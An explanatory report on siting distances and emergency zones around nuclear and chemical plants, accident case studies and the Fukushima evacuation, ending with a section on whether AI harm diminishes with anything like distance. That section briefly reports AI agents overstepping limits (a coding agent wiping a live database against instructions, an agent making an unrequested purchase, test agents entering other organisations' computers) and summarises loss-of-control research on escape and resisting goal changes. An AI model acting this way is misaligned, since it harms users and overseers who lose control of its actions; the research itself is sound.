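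The regulator is now the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). It asks councils to consult it about building on the site, in the emergency planning zone, and in an outer zone around some sites. In 2020 ONR proposed an outer zone of at least three kilometres around every nuclear site. The minimum was mainly meant to protect the nuclear plant, since an explosion or toxic release at a new factory nearby could damage it or incapacitate its staff. Orano (2021), a nuclear company, reviewed the proposal for ONR and agreed with the three kilometres. It also concluded that ONR could reduce a proposed 30-kilometre zone for major developments, such as chemical plants, to 12 kilometres. For airports, rocket launch sites and reservoirs, it recommended consultation at any distance.

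### The emergency planning zone

Siting rules limit where a company may build a reactor and how many people may live nearby. The emergency planning zone is a separate protection: the area around a nuclear plant where authorities prepare to shelter or evacuate people. It does not limit how many people live there, and unlike empty land around the plant, it helps only if people act during the accident.

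American power reactors have two emergency zones. The first has a radius of about 10 miles and is meant to protect people from the plume, which they can breathe in and which irradiates them from outside. The second has a radius of about 50 miles and is meant to protect them from contaminated food and water.

Both distances come from NUREG-0396, a 1978 report by a joint task force of the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The task force considered accidents ranging from those that plant designers had planned for to the worst core melts, and took estimates of their likelihood and size from a federal study of reactor risk. It then compared the doses at various distances with the EPA's protective action guides, the doses at which authorities should consider sheltering or evacuating people. For the plume, the guides were 1 to 5 rem to the whole body.

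The task force chose 10 miles for four reasons:

- The accidents that designers had planned for would not exceed the guides beyond that distance.
- Most core melts would not exceed them either.
- The worst core melts could exceed the guides farther out, but would generally not cause immediately life-threatening doses there.
- Detailed preparation within 10 miles would give the authorities a base from which to extend their response.

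People beyond 10 miles may therefore still need protection. The task force judged that contamination of food and water would generally stay below the guides beyond 50 miles, partly because shifts in the wind would spread it out. It also estimated that the food guides were about as likely to be exceeded at 50 miles as the plume guides were at 10.

Preparation is most detailed within 10 miles. If the operator declares a General Emergency, the NRC's highest emergency class, the authorities promptly start protective action and need not wait for proof that radioactive material has escaped. Fixed sirens are the traditional way to warn residents, and crews travel set routes to alert people if the sirens fail. Phone alerts are a newer alternative. The operator must estimate how long an evacuation would take and hold an exercise before the reactor starts up. Where a zone extends beyond the site, the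 Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) assesses the local authorities' plans, and the NRC uses its findings to decide whether the plans are adequate.

The response in the 50-mile zone is slower because people could be exposed through contaminated food and water for weeks or months after an accident. Plans there cover testing food and water and keeping people from consuming anything contaminated.

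### Smaller zones for smaller reactors

The 10-mile distance came from calculations for large water-cooled reactors. Developers now want to sell much smaller ones, some with other coolants. These contain less radioactive material, and their accidents may develop more slowly and release less of it. The older rule already allowed the NRC to set the zones case by case for gas-cooled reactors and for those with thermal power below 250 megawatts.

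In November 2023 the NRC added an alternative set of emergency rules, 10 CFR 50.160, for reactors that do not use ordinary water as coolant, small modular reactors with a thermal power below 1,000 megawatts, and certain other facilities. Their plume zone covers only the area that meets both of the following criteria, which the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposal of July 2026, describes:

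- The projected dose exceeds 1 rem over 96 hours, taking into account how likely the accidents are, what they release and when, and the weather.
- People need protective measures that the authorities have decided on in advance and can start promptly.

Suppose an accident at a large reactor would give people 10 miles away a dose of 1 rem, and an accident at a small reactor would release a hundredth as much radioactive material. If the dose falls with distance to the power of 1.5, the small reactor's accident would give people 1 rem at about 0.46 miles. If the site's fence were half a mile from the reactor, an emergency zone covering doses of 1 rem or more would stay within the operator's land.

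When an emergency zone ends at the plant's fence, the NRC no longer has to decide whether the surrounding towns' plans are adequate. Ordinary local emergency services would deal with anything outside the fence, as they already do for research reactors and power reactors being dismantled.

The 1 rem criterion does not require an applicant to show the NRC that no accident could ever give more than 1 rem beyond the zone. If doses can exceed that, the applicant considers how likely the accidents are and whether a prepared, immediate response is necessary. A severe but very improbable accident may therefore have little effect on the size of the zone. As with a chemical plant's worst "credible" accident, much depends on how likely accidents are estimated to be.

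### The NRC's 2026 proposal

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The NRC (2026) announced a large part of the result on 1 July 2026 and called it the most comprehensive modernisation of reactor licensing in decades. The proposal has more than 550 pages and could save the agency and the industry up to $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Its main changes to distances and zones are these:

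| | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Plume zone, large reactor | About 10 miles | Generally about 2 to 10 miles |
| Plume zone, thermal power below 300 megawatts | Decided case by case for most | Can end at the site boundary |
| Food and water | Zone of about 50 miles for large reactors | No fixed zone, but plans must still cover both |
| Rules under 10 CFR 50.160 | Small and non-water-cooled reactors | All reactors |
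| Distance to a population centre | At least 1⅓ times the low population zone | Denser sites possible if the applicant can justify them |

A 2-mile circle has only a twenty-fifth of the area of a 10-mile circle. Existing plants could ask to shrink their zones too, but the state, local and tribal governments concerned would have to agree first. Applicants would describe how they had coordinated with those governments instead of submitting the governments' response plans. The NRC would also stop requiring operators to check between censuses whether population growth had made their evacuation estimates out of date.

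Under the siting change, the NRC would still prefer thinly populated areas, but an applicant could justify a denser site, even one inside a centre of more than about 25,000 residents, by comparing "societal risks" with "societal benefits". The risks include a higher total dose across the population and greater economic damage after an accident. One benefit the NRC cites is the reuse of a retired fossil-fuel plant's infrastructure. The option would apply to both large and small reactors. It would bring the older licensing routes into line with Part 53, a newer route for which the NRC recently wrote similar rules.

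The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 16 July 2026, and the public had until 31 August to comment. It had apparently not become final by late November, although the NRC had completed other rules under the same order. An October rule lets applicants reuse test data from government reactor programmes, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. A rule on licensing hearings followed on 3 November, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Neither rule changes the siting distances.

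### Should better engineering buy a shorter distance?

Supporters of shorter distances can point to research since 1978. The NRC cites its later studies of severe accidents, including how much radioactive material would escape and how quickly, as evidence that the 10-mile calculation was too cautious. It also says many studies of small and advanced reactors have found no need for extensive zones. Chairman Ho Nieh said the proposal would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism".

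Evacuation is also dangerous, as the one around Fukushima showed in 2011. If a zone is too large, the authorities could move people who would have been safer at home. The NRC prefers to prepare for immediate evacuation only in the area at most risk, and to decide what to do farther out based on actual conditions. It argues that the staff, equipment and plans for a small zone can also support a wider response. That is plausible for phone alerts and radiation monitoring, but less convincing for evacuating a town that has never planned or practised it.

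The NRC says its smaller zones would match international standards. For reactors above 1,000 megawatts of thermal power, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends an innermost precautionary action zone of 3 to 5 kilometres (about 2 to 3 miles), where people act before any significant release. But the IAEA also recommends preparing urgent action in a second zone, which extends 15 to 30 kilometres for the largest reactors. The American 10-mile zone, at 16 kilometres, is at the lower end of that range.

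Requiring long distances also rules out sites that already have power lines and cooling water, and puts reactors farther from the people who use their electricity or heat. If a small reactor can't release enough radioactive material to harm its neighbours, keeping the land around it empty doesn't make them safer.

The argument for keeping the distance is that the design analysis might be wrong. The Atomic Energy Commission wrote in 1962 that safeguards for novel and unproven designs should reflect "the lack of certainty that only experience can provide", though it accepted either isolation or engineered features as safeguards. Many of the reactors that would gain most from the 2026 proposal have little or no operating record, and an unknown flaw in a design could cause its safety systems to fail and also invalidate the calculation of the zone. The British density test avoids this problem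 because it does not depend on the reactor's design.

Even when the design behaves as expected, the dose calculations are imprecise. The NRC says that for doses below 25 rem, the distance at which a given dose occurs can vary by kilometres, which may be as much as the whole radius of a 2-mile zone. The agency concludes that it should not apply the 1 rem criterion strictly at the boundary. The same imprecision could equally be a reason to add a margin of a few kilometres to a small zone.

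The source of the reduction in risk also matters. A reactor that contains few fission products cannot release much, whatever breaks, but a larger reactor with an excellent containment could still release a lot if the containment failed. The NRC's proposal uses this distinction in one place. Applicants would qualify for simpler site investigations if the dose at the edge of the exclusion area stayed below 25 rem in an "unmitigated" accident. The NRC chose this test because an earthquake, for example, could disable all the safety controls at once.

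The 1950 formula gives a distance of about 5.5 miles for a 300-megawatt reactor, while the NRC would let the emergency zone for a reactor just below that size end at the fence. The two distances serve different purposes, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much depends on design. But the reactors are nearly the same size, so most of the difference must come from confidence that the fission products would stay inside.

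That confidence depends on somebody checking the analysis, and the NRC is reducing some of its checks. It has proposed letting operators change certain calculation methods without NRC review if they have an acceptable programme for testing their models. In November 2026 it also issued a rule limiting the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, its independent panel of experts, to reviews required by law and "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The committee will not review emergency preparedness outside the site, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. The committee would still review new designs, and its chairman has said the rule reflects its mission. The NRC has also lost staff, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those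 who left were "the very senior, most experienced folks", as FedScoop reports.

A mistake about an emergency zone is easier to correct than a mistake about a site, because a nearby city can't be moved. If a new design turned out to be less safe than expected, the NRC could order a wider zone, and towns could install sirens and practise evacuation, though this might take years. The choice of site would also have to hold for a long time, since the same proposal would let operators renew their licences for 40 years at a time instead of 20, and some existing plants could run for 100 or even 120 years.

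The evidence therefore supports smaller emergency zones better than it supports building reactors in cities, at least until the new designs have run for some years. The case for building in more densely populated areas is stronger for very small reactors, because the amount of radioactive material they hold limits the harm an accident could do. For large reactors, the applicant would have to weigh a fairly certain benefit, such as an existing grid connection, against a very unlikely accident that could contaminate a city. The NRC has not yet written guidance on how to make that comparison.

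## Have separation rules reduced harm?

Separation rules have probably saved lives near hazardous plants, but nobody knows how many. A controlled test would require a government to keep some towns well away from chemical works, let others build up to the fence, and wait decades for accidents. Researchers have instead compared accidents, modelled hypothetical ones, and studied whether planners apply the rules.

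The accidents are a skewed sample, because investigators go where something went badly wrong. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) lists 13 of the agency's investigations in which land use was an issue. One of them concerned a refinery fire after which about 15,000 people sought medical treatment. Nobody keeps a matching list of fires that did little harm because the land around the plant was empty.

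### Four accidents

| Accident | Hazard | Nearest homes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enschede, Netherlands, May 2000 | About 177 tonnes of fireworks | Across the street | 23 |
| Toulouse, France, September 2001 | 300 to 400 tonnes of ammonium nitrate | A few hundred metres away | 30 |
| Buncefield, England, December 2005 | More than 300 tonnes of spilled petrol | At the edge of the site | 0 |
| West, Texas, April 2013 | 40 to 60 tons of ammonium nitrate, of which about 30 exploded | Houses about 110 metres from the boundary, flats about 140 metres from the plant | 15 |

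A fireworks company in Enschede kept its stock in the middle of a residential district. The official Dutch inquiry, led by Marten Oosting, found that much of the stock was more explosive than the licence allowed. Judged by the licence, the houses looked safe, because mild consumer fireworks need very little space around them.

The Toulouse plant opened in the 1920s outside the city, which later grew around it. The shed that exploded held ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can detonate if it is heated or contaminated. Government inspectors found that the operator's safety study had not properly considered an explosion there, and planners had based their restricted zones on other kinds of accident. Most of the dead were on the site, but nearly 9,000 people were injured, according to the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on land use planning and the control of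 societal risk* (2008).

Buncefield is a fuel depot near Hemel Hempstead, north of London. A gauge stuck while a pipeline was filling a tank, the automatic cut-off did not work, and petrol ran down the outside of the tank for about forty minutes. The vapour formed a cloud two metres deep, which drifted into the car parks of neighbouring offices before it exploded.

Since 1983 HSE had based its consultation distance on a burning pool of petrol rather than an explosion. The distance was 250 metres at first, 190 from 1996 and 185 from 2001. The explosion caused sizeable damage out to 800 metres, according to the French Ministry of Environment's *Explosions followed by fire outbreak at an oil storage depot* (2007). The same report gives a pressure of 700 to 1,000 millibars (10 to 15 pounds per square inch) where the cloud ignited, whereas a standard model would have predicted 20 to 50 millibars.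 HSE later extended the outer limit at large petrol depots to 400 metres.

The distance does little to explain why nobody died. The cloud exploded at 06.01 on a Sunday, when the offices were almost empty. The blast destroyed the premises of about 20 businesses employing 500 people, and badly damaged those of another 60 employing 3,500. It injured 43 people, mostly with broken glass. The same explosion on a weekday afternoon would probably have killed many office workers.

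In West, a town of about 2,800 people, a fire broke out one evening at a fertiliser store, and about 20 minutes later part of the stock detonated. The blast injured more than 260 people and damaged more than 150 buildings outside the site, including a nursing home and three schools. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the store's location had made the consequences worse, and that buffer zones or barricades could have made them much less severe. It also noted that an explosion during school hours could have hurt many more children and adults.

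### How the gap closes

When the West store opened in 1962, it stood among open fields with one house about 250 feet away. By 1972, a nursing home and a group of houses stood about 500 feet from it. A park, flats and two schools followed, most of them even closer. Each new street and water main attracted more development nearby.

About nine homes stood on the edge of the Buncefield site in 1968. Most of the building around the depot took place between the mid-1960s and the early 1980s. In 2000 one of the nine homes became five, which put more households beside the tanks without any new plots.

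HSE's advice had only a modest effect around the Buncefield depot. Between 1991 and 2005, planners sent it 28 applications for building nearby. It advised against four and attached conditions to seven, and as far as the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board could tell, the council followed the advice. By then, however, most of the neighbours were already there.

This kind of growth is hard to notice when HSE assesses each proposal separately. The software that gives most of HSE's advice cannot account for HSE's earlier objections to schemes at the same place, so HSE expects councils to remember them. British planning law also groups similar uses of buildings into classes, and an owner can generally switch uses within a class without permission. HSE may therefore never hear that a building it accepted now holds more people, or people who are harder to evacuate.

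New separation rules rarely bind older sites. West, Texas, adopted its first zoning rules in 1967, five years after the fertiliser store opened, and later zoned all land in the city as residential except for existing businesses. The company also kept its fertiliser on a part of the property outside the city limits, so the city's zoning did not cover it.

Some hazards fall outside the rules. US federal agencies set separation distances for explosives and for liquefied natural gas, but fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate did not count as an explosive or as a regulated hazardous substance for these purposes, so nobody had to work out a distance for the store in West. The Texas Tribune (2016) reported that 83% of the 40 places in Texas that store the fertiliser were within a quarter of a mile of a home. It also reported that the safety board can investigate but cannot enforce its recommendations.

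Planners can also disregard safety information. In Thessaloniki, Greece, the authority issued permits for two residential buildings in a high-risk zone near a hazardous plant because the land was zoned for housing. It had not considered the operator's safety report. Greece's highest administrative court revoked both permits in 2015.

### How well countries apply the Seveso rules

The Thessaloniki case comes from *A Critical Review of the Implementation of the Seveso III Directive* (2025), which compares Greece, Cyprus and Slovakia. The review draws on laws and plans, examinations of particular sites, and the researchers' own experience as planning consultants. It covers four requirements of Article 13: distances in land-use plans, control of new building, action on existing dangers, and consultation.

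They found Greece the weakest. Its national plan for industry has no rules for these plants, and regional plans contradict each other. One industrial area near Thessaloniki spans two municipalities, only one of which allows new hazardous plants. A 2005 law also gave existing plants the right to operate for another 20 years, whatever the local plan said. Applying the safety reports strictly might not be workable either, because it would mean refusing every application across a large part of the city.

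Slovakia has clear, binding zones and bans new housing inside them. But the zones around the Slovnaft refinery in Bratislava look smaller than those around similar plants. The refinery dates from 1895, and the city later grew out to it. The researchers suspect that officials drew the zones to avoid existing homes. Zones drawn that way would appear to comply fully with the rules, even with homes just outside them.

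Cyprus did best in the study. Its labour inspectors compare the risk at a site with the vulnerability of the people who would use it, and planners have published criteria to follow. Yet Cyprus also had the worst accident the study describes. The planning rules did not cover military bases, and in 2011 munitions exploded at a naval base at Mari, killing 13 people, including soldiers and firefighters. The blast also damaged the neighbouring power station, which supplied half the island's electricity.

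The study measures how well governments carry out the rules. It does not count accidents or injuries, and one or two cases per country are too few to show whether Greek plants harm more people than Cypriot ones. Few studies like it exist, and most of the literature on the directive is about how to calculate risk.

*Planning For Safety*, a survey of Europe by Basta and Jongejan (2005), reports that Britain and the Netherlands had been developing systematic methods since the early 1980s, while French and Italian rules were recent and most new member states were still writing theirs. A fair comparison of results would have to allow for these head starts and for how crowded each country already was.

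### Buying the distance back

After Toulouse, France tried to correct its past decisions. A law of July 2003 required technological risk prevention plans around the country's most dangerous existing plants, which has led to about 390 plans. Operators first had to reduce the danger at source as far as they reasonably could, and the plans then dealt with the remaining risk to neighbours.

Where the threat to life is greatest, the authorities can force owners to sell their homes. In slightly less dangerous places, owners can require the local authority to buy their homes. Farther away, people stay but may have to strengthen their homes, for example with shatter-resistant windows or a room that keeps gas out. The state, the operator and local authorities share the cost of the purchases, usually in equal parts, and subsidies cover most of the building work.

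Lawmakers set a five-year deadline for the programme, but by 2008 officials had finished only a handful of plans. They had approved more than half by about 2013, ten years after the law, and the rest took longer. Purchases and building work cost hundreds of millions of euros, on top of what operators spent on their own plants. For comparison, the French Ministry of Environment expected the Buncefield accident alone to cost more than €750 million, though both figures are rough.

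In Cyprus, a cluster of oil refineries and fuel stores stood next to a densely populated part of Larnaca, and the government negotiated until all of them had moved to a heavy industry zone. It also persuaded an ammunition company in a residential area to hold less hazardous material, so the site no longer counted as a Seveso establishment. Moving a plant can be cheaper than moving a neighbourhood, but it requires a suitable site. In Bratislava, people have debated moving the refinery for decades, but it is still there because of its size and importance to the economy.

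Separation also prevents some homes and workplaces from being built, a loss that does not appear in budgets. The council responsible for Buncefield estimated that a plan for 12,000 new houses nearby would need 18,000 new jobs to be viable. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board rejected over-cautious restrictions as a long-term solution, but it also wanted action at existing sites where too many people were at risk.

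### The evacuation at Fukushima

Around reactors, authorities also rely on evacuating people after an accident has begun. At Fukushima, the evacuation itself did serious harm.

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. That evening the Japanese government ordered everybody within 3 kilometres to leave. It extended the order to 10 kilometres early the next morning and to 20 kilometres that evening. On 15 March it told people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors. In April it added places farther to the north-west, where fallout could have given residents a dose of 20 millisieverts (2 rem) within a year. The United States advised its citizens to stay 50 miles (80 kilometres) away.

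About 160,000 people left, some without being ordered to. Japan had prepared for evacuation only within 8 to 10 kilometres, so hospitals and care homes farther out had to improvise. Even inside that area, the preparations did not protect the frailest people. Around 50 elderly patients died during or soon after the evacuation, many after long bus journeys without proper care. Most came from Futaba Hospital and a linked care home, about 4.5 kilometres from the plant.

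The harm from radiation was much smaller, as far as anyone can tell. UNSCEAR, the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, concluded in its 2020 report that no health effects among residents could be directly attributed to radiation, and that any future increase in cancer was unlikely to be detectable. *Worldwide health effects of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident* (Ten Hoeve and Jacobson, 2012) gives a higher estimate, about 130 eventual cancer deaths worldwide, with a range from 15 to 1,100. Its method assumes that even tiny doses carry a proportionate risk. This assumption is common in radiation protection but hard to verify.

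Fukushima Prefecture has recognised more than 2,300 deaths as "disaster-related", meaning that the disaster contributed to them indirectly, for example through exhaustion or interrupted medical care. The nuclear evacuation did not cause all of these deaths, because the count also includes people who lost their homes to the tsunami. But the neighbouring prefecture of Miyagi recognised fewer than 1,000 disaster-related deaths, even though the earthquake and tsunami killed several times as many people there as in Fukushima. The evacuation probably accounts for much of the difference.

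Some researchers conclude that most people should not have had to move away permanently. In *J-value assessment of relocation measures* (2017), Waddington, Thomas and colleagues compared the cost of relocation with what people typically sacrifice for the same gain in life expectancy. They calculated that even in the worst-affected towns, residents who stayed would have lost less than three months of life on average. By this test, none of the 160,000 relocations was justified.

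One reply is that the government had to decide without knowing how the accident would end. Several reactors were out of control, and most of the radioactive material happened to blow out to sea. In late March 2011 the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission drew up a worst case in which people up to 250 kilometres away, including those in Tokyo, might have had to leave. Doses were also low partly because people left. UNSCEAR estimated that evacuation spared some adults up to about 50 millisieverts.

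Others blame the way the evacuation was run. *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) found that death rates among evacuated residents were about 2.7 times as high as before the accident. But the rates varied widely between homes, which suggests that better care during the move could have prevented many of the deaths.

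These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Waddington and colleagues were judging a relocation that lasted years, while the case for the evacuation is strongest for the first days. A reasonable policy would move healthy people early, let frail patients shelter until proper transport and care were ready, and bring people home much sooner. That takes preparation. Japan has since extended its planning zone to about 30 kilometres, but a larger zone would not have been enough on its own, since Futaba Hospital was already inside the old one.

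### What distance has and has not done

The best-supported claim for separation distances is that buildings farther from a blast suffer less damage. The cube-root rule for military explosives allows a rough check on the explosion in West, Texas. At K = 40, 30 tons (60,000 pounds) would require about 1,570 feet. Ammonium nitrate is a weaker explosive than TNT, but even if only a third of the weight counts, the distance is about 1,090 feet. The flats where two residents died were 450 feet away, and the nursing home and the nearest school were within about 630 feet. Under either calculation, the rule would have excluded all of these buildings.

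A safety distance protects only people who stay outside it, so it would not have saved most of those killed in West. Twelve of the 15 dead were emergency responders who had gone to the fire. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the local fire department was probably unaware that the fertiliser could detonate. A safety distance could have prevented at most three of the deaths, and probably many of the 260 injuries.

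There is still dispute over how far out the limits need to go. After Buncefield, HSE commissioned *Review of significance of societal risk*, which concluded that large petrol depots did not need separate limits on societal risk, provided that HSE strictly controlled building close to the tanks. It proposed a 150-metre zone with no normally occupied buildings. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board wanted planners to count the whole population around every major hazard site, because many small planning decisions can add up. The study's conclusion is plausible for petrol, since people close to the tanks face most of the danger. It would apply poorly to a chlorine plant, whose gas can kill much farther away.

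Any separation distance also depends on planners anticipating the right accident. In Enschede, Toulouse and Buncefield, planners had assumed a milder accident than the one that happened, or a different kind, so the distances were wrong from the start.

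## Does harm from AI weaken with anything comparable to distance?

The planners at Toulouse and Buncefield chose the wrong distances, but adequate distances existed. No distance is adequate for most of the harm that people fear from AI, because that harm can reach someone on another continent as easily as someone next door. Another measure might still take the place of distance, if harm reliably falls as that measure increases.

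### Five kinds of harm

A hacker who uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers can work from anywhere with an internet connection, so moving the hospital 50 kilometres away would not help. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, cites analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. Distance matters in such attacks only if they have a physical effect. If a hacker opens a valve at a chlorine plant, for example, the empty land around the plant protects the neighbours as it would after any other leak.

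A model can explain to a person in any country how to make a nerve agent, but the nerve agent itself weakens with distance, much as chlorine does. However, a safety distance has to be measured from a known point, and nobody knows in advance where an attacker will strike. A contagious virus doesn't weaken with distance in the same way, because each infected person produces more of it. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

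Mass persuasion reaches people through their screens, so living far from an AI developer's offices doesn't protect them. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments, AI-generated content can be as persuasive as content written by people, and at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Exposure differs from place to place because AI adoption varies. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%.

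An agent that goes beyond its instructions can damage whatever its accounts and passwords give it access to. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, mention a coding agent that wiped a live database despite instructions to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. In 2026, agents that AI companies were testing got into other organisations' computers. In all these cases the damage depended on what the agent could reach through its connections.

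The last kind of harm is the failure of a model that many services share. A clinic in Lima and a bank in Oslo could lose the same model at the same time, while a shop across the street from the data centre would be unaffected if it used a different one.

### Why distance drops out

Harm from AI mostly does not weaken with distance as blasts and gas clouds do, because people can use AI systems remotely and copy them easily, and faults in these systems appear everywhere at once.

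Most people use AI models remotely. A signal in an optical fibre covers 20,000 kilometres, half the Earth's circumference, in about a tenth of a second, and equipment along the way keeps it at full strength. Remote access therefore removes both the weakening and the delay that distance provides against a drifting gas cloud.

A trained model is easy to copy because it is a file of numbers, known as its weights. If the file takes up a terabyte, someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy it in a little over two hours. The original is still there afterwards, whereas a tonne of chlorine that leaks in one town cannot also leak in another. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that people can keep sharing published information at almost no cost even after its first host has deleted it. One of their examples is the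 US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the encryption method RSA.

Every copy of a model also has the same weaknesses. If 100 hospitals each use a different system, and each system fails independently on one day in 1,000, an average of 0.1 hospitals are affected per day, and ten are almost never affected together. If all 100 instead use one model that fails on one day in 1,000, the average and each hospital's own risk stay the same. But about once every three years, all 100 are affected on the same day, and there is nowhere to send the patients. In chemical regulators' terms, sharing the model leaves individual risk unchanged but raises societal risk.

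### Where place still matters

Some AI systems have geographic limits. Robotaxi companies confine their cars to areas they have mapped in detail, and a car can hit only people who are near it. Aviation authorities restrict drone flights around airports, and some drones carry software that uses satellite positioning to keep them out. Distance protects people here because the hazard is a physical object that has to reach them. The boundary is often only software, though, so an update or a false satellite signal can disable it. A flaw in a robotaxi's software could also cause the same mistake in every city where the company operates.

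Cutting a computer off from outside networks is more like leaving an empty field around a plant. Armed forces and intelligence agencies keep secret material on separate networks, and an AI system that runs only on such a network cannot attack the public internet directly. But people still carry files between networks. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010, probably got in on a USB stick. Isolation also does not protect people who depend on equipment the AI system controls, such as soldiers using weapons it operates.

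Companies withhold some models from whole countries, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in China and Russia. Keeping a model out of a country does little to protect people there, since a hacker in a permitted country can still use it to attack a hospital in an excluded one. Users in excluded countries can also disguise where they are.

The location of a data centre matters for other reasons, including power and security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the example of Amazon's cloud business, which has a 960-megawatt campus that runs on electricity from a nuclear plant. Sastry and colleagues note that a country that relies on data centres abroad is vulnerable to espionage, sabotage, price rises and political interference. Location also determines which government can inspect a data centre or cut off its electricity.

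Unlike a reactor, a dangerous model in a data centre would put the people next door at no more risk than anyone else it could reach.

### Is there a uranium for AI?

Regulators can draw a circle around a reactor only if they know where it is. This is easier because reactors and bombs both need materials that few countries can produce. Plutonium and enriched uranium are excludable, meaning that their holders can keep others from getting them.

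According to *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, AI has no equivalent to uranium. Nuclear controls work like an export cartel, which needs to control something that nobody can get elsewhere. Trained models are software, which companies have commercial reasons to spread. The closest thing to uranium is the computing power that advanced chips provide. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of these chips, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of them to China. Chinese firms may also catch up in time, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed.

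Others see chips as a good substitute for uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium", because chips are physical objects that officials can locate and track. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why chips are easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models:

- Large data centres are hard to hide, because they fill big buildings and use a lot of power.
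- Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.
- Officials can count chips and measure their speed.
- Very few companies can make them.

Chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment in one respect, because they can have fewer suppliers. Each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, watches over has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company.

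Sastry and colleagues also set out where the comparison fails. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect at a border. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not which models run inside it. The biggest problem is that anyone with moderate expertise who gets hold of a model's weights can skip the expensive training, and may need only a few dozen chips to run a copy. By contrast, someone who knows how a bomb works still needs the uranium to build one. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI. She concludes that the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

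Much of the disagreement comes from treating training and use as one thing. Chip controls can limit who trains the most capable models, but they do much less to limit who uses a model once its weights are public. Both sides accept that the controls gain time. Sastry and colleagues suggest that such controls may affect when a capability spreads rather than whether it does, and AI Frontiers describes export controls as providing a window before competitors catch up. The two sides disagree about how long that window lasts and whether it is worth the effort.

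### What could stand in for distance

One candidate is **reach**, meaning the systems and accounts that an AI system can act on, but reach does not grow smoothly. An agent with access to a single inbox may also be able to get into a bank account and a company's payroll, because many websites let people reset a password by email. An extra 100 metres around a chlorine plant has a fairly predictable effect, whereas one more permission may let an agent act on no new systems or on a thousand.

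Harm from AI also depends on how many people and services rely on the model. Stix and colleagues estimate the cost of a scenario in which an AI email assistant gradually makes its users more anxious. They assume that an extra 1% of American adults, 2.74 million people, develop an anxiety disorder, at a medical cost of $2,305 each. The total is $6.3 billion a year, although no single user suffers a disaster. The cost would fall in proportion if fewer people were affected.

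Spreading users across several models is less effective than a longer safety distance, which usually reduces both the worst accident and the average harm. Suppose one model serves 200 banks and fails once a year. Replacing it with four models that each serve 50 banks and fail once a year would cut the worst day from 200 banks to 50, but there would be four bad days a year instead of one, so the average bank would be no better off. The four models might also fail together if their developers trained them on much the same data.

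The third candidate is **time to prepare**, which distance gives to people downwind of a gas leak. With AI, the delay runs from when a few people have a dangerous capability until many do. In that time, software companies can fix the flaws that new models can find. Chip controls may lengthen the delay. It is also longer because open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind the best models that companies keep to themselves. But the delay protects only those who use it to prepare.

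### Apollo Research's proposal

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive and other dangerous behaviour, has proposed limits mainly on reach. They are meant to prevent loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to find out what writers mean by "loss of control". They found 40 scenarios, 12 of them specific enough for a rough estimate of the economic damage. They set the line between minor and serious events at about $1.4 billion, based on a US government threshold for national-level events. They call cases below this line, such as the wiped database, "deviation". In eight of the 12 scenarios, the damage is severe but people can eventually contain it ("bounded" loss of control). The other four end in human extinction ("strict" loss of control).

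The obvious way to prevent loss of control is to measure what a model can do and restrict the dangerous ones. Stix and colleagues call that approach "intuitive and ideal" but do not think policymakers can rely on it yet, for these reasons:

- **Which capabilities matter is disputed.** The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* lists persuasion and offensive hacking, among others. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes tendencies such as seeking power and resisting changes to its goals.
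- **So is what each capability consists of.** For example, researchers disagree about whether a model must be able to copy itself before it can get away and survive on its own.
- **Nobody knows what level is dangerous.** One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Google DeepMind's was a substantial acceleration of AI progress. Neither directly measures the risk of losing control.
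- **Capabilities can combine.** A model might stay below the threshold for each of two capabilities and still be dangerous because it has both.

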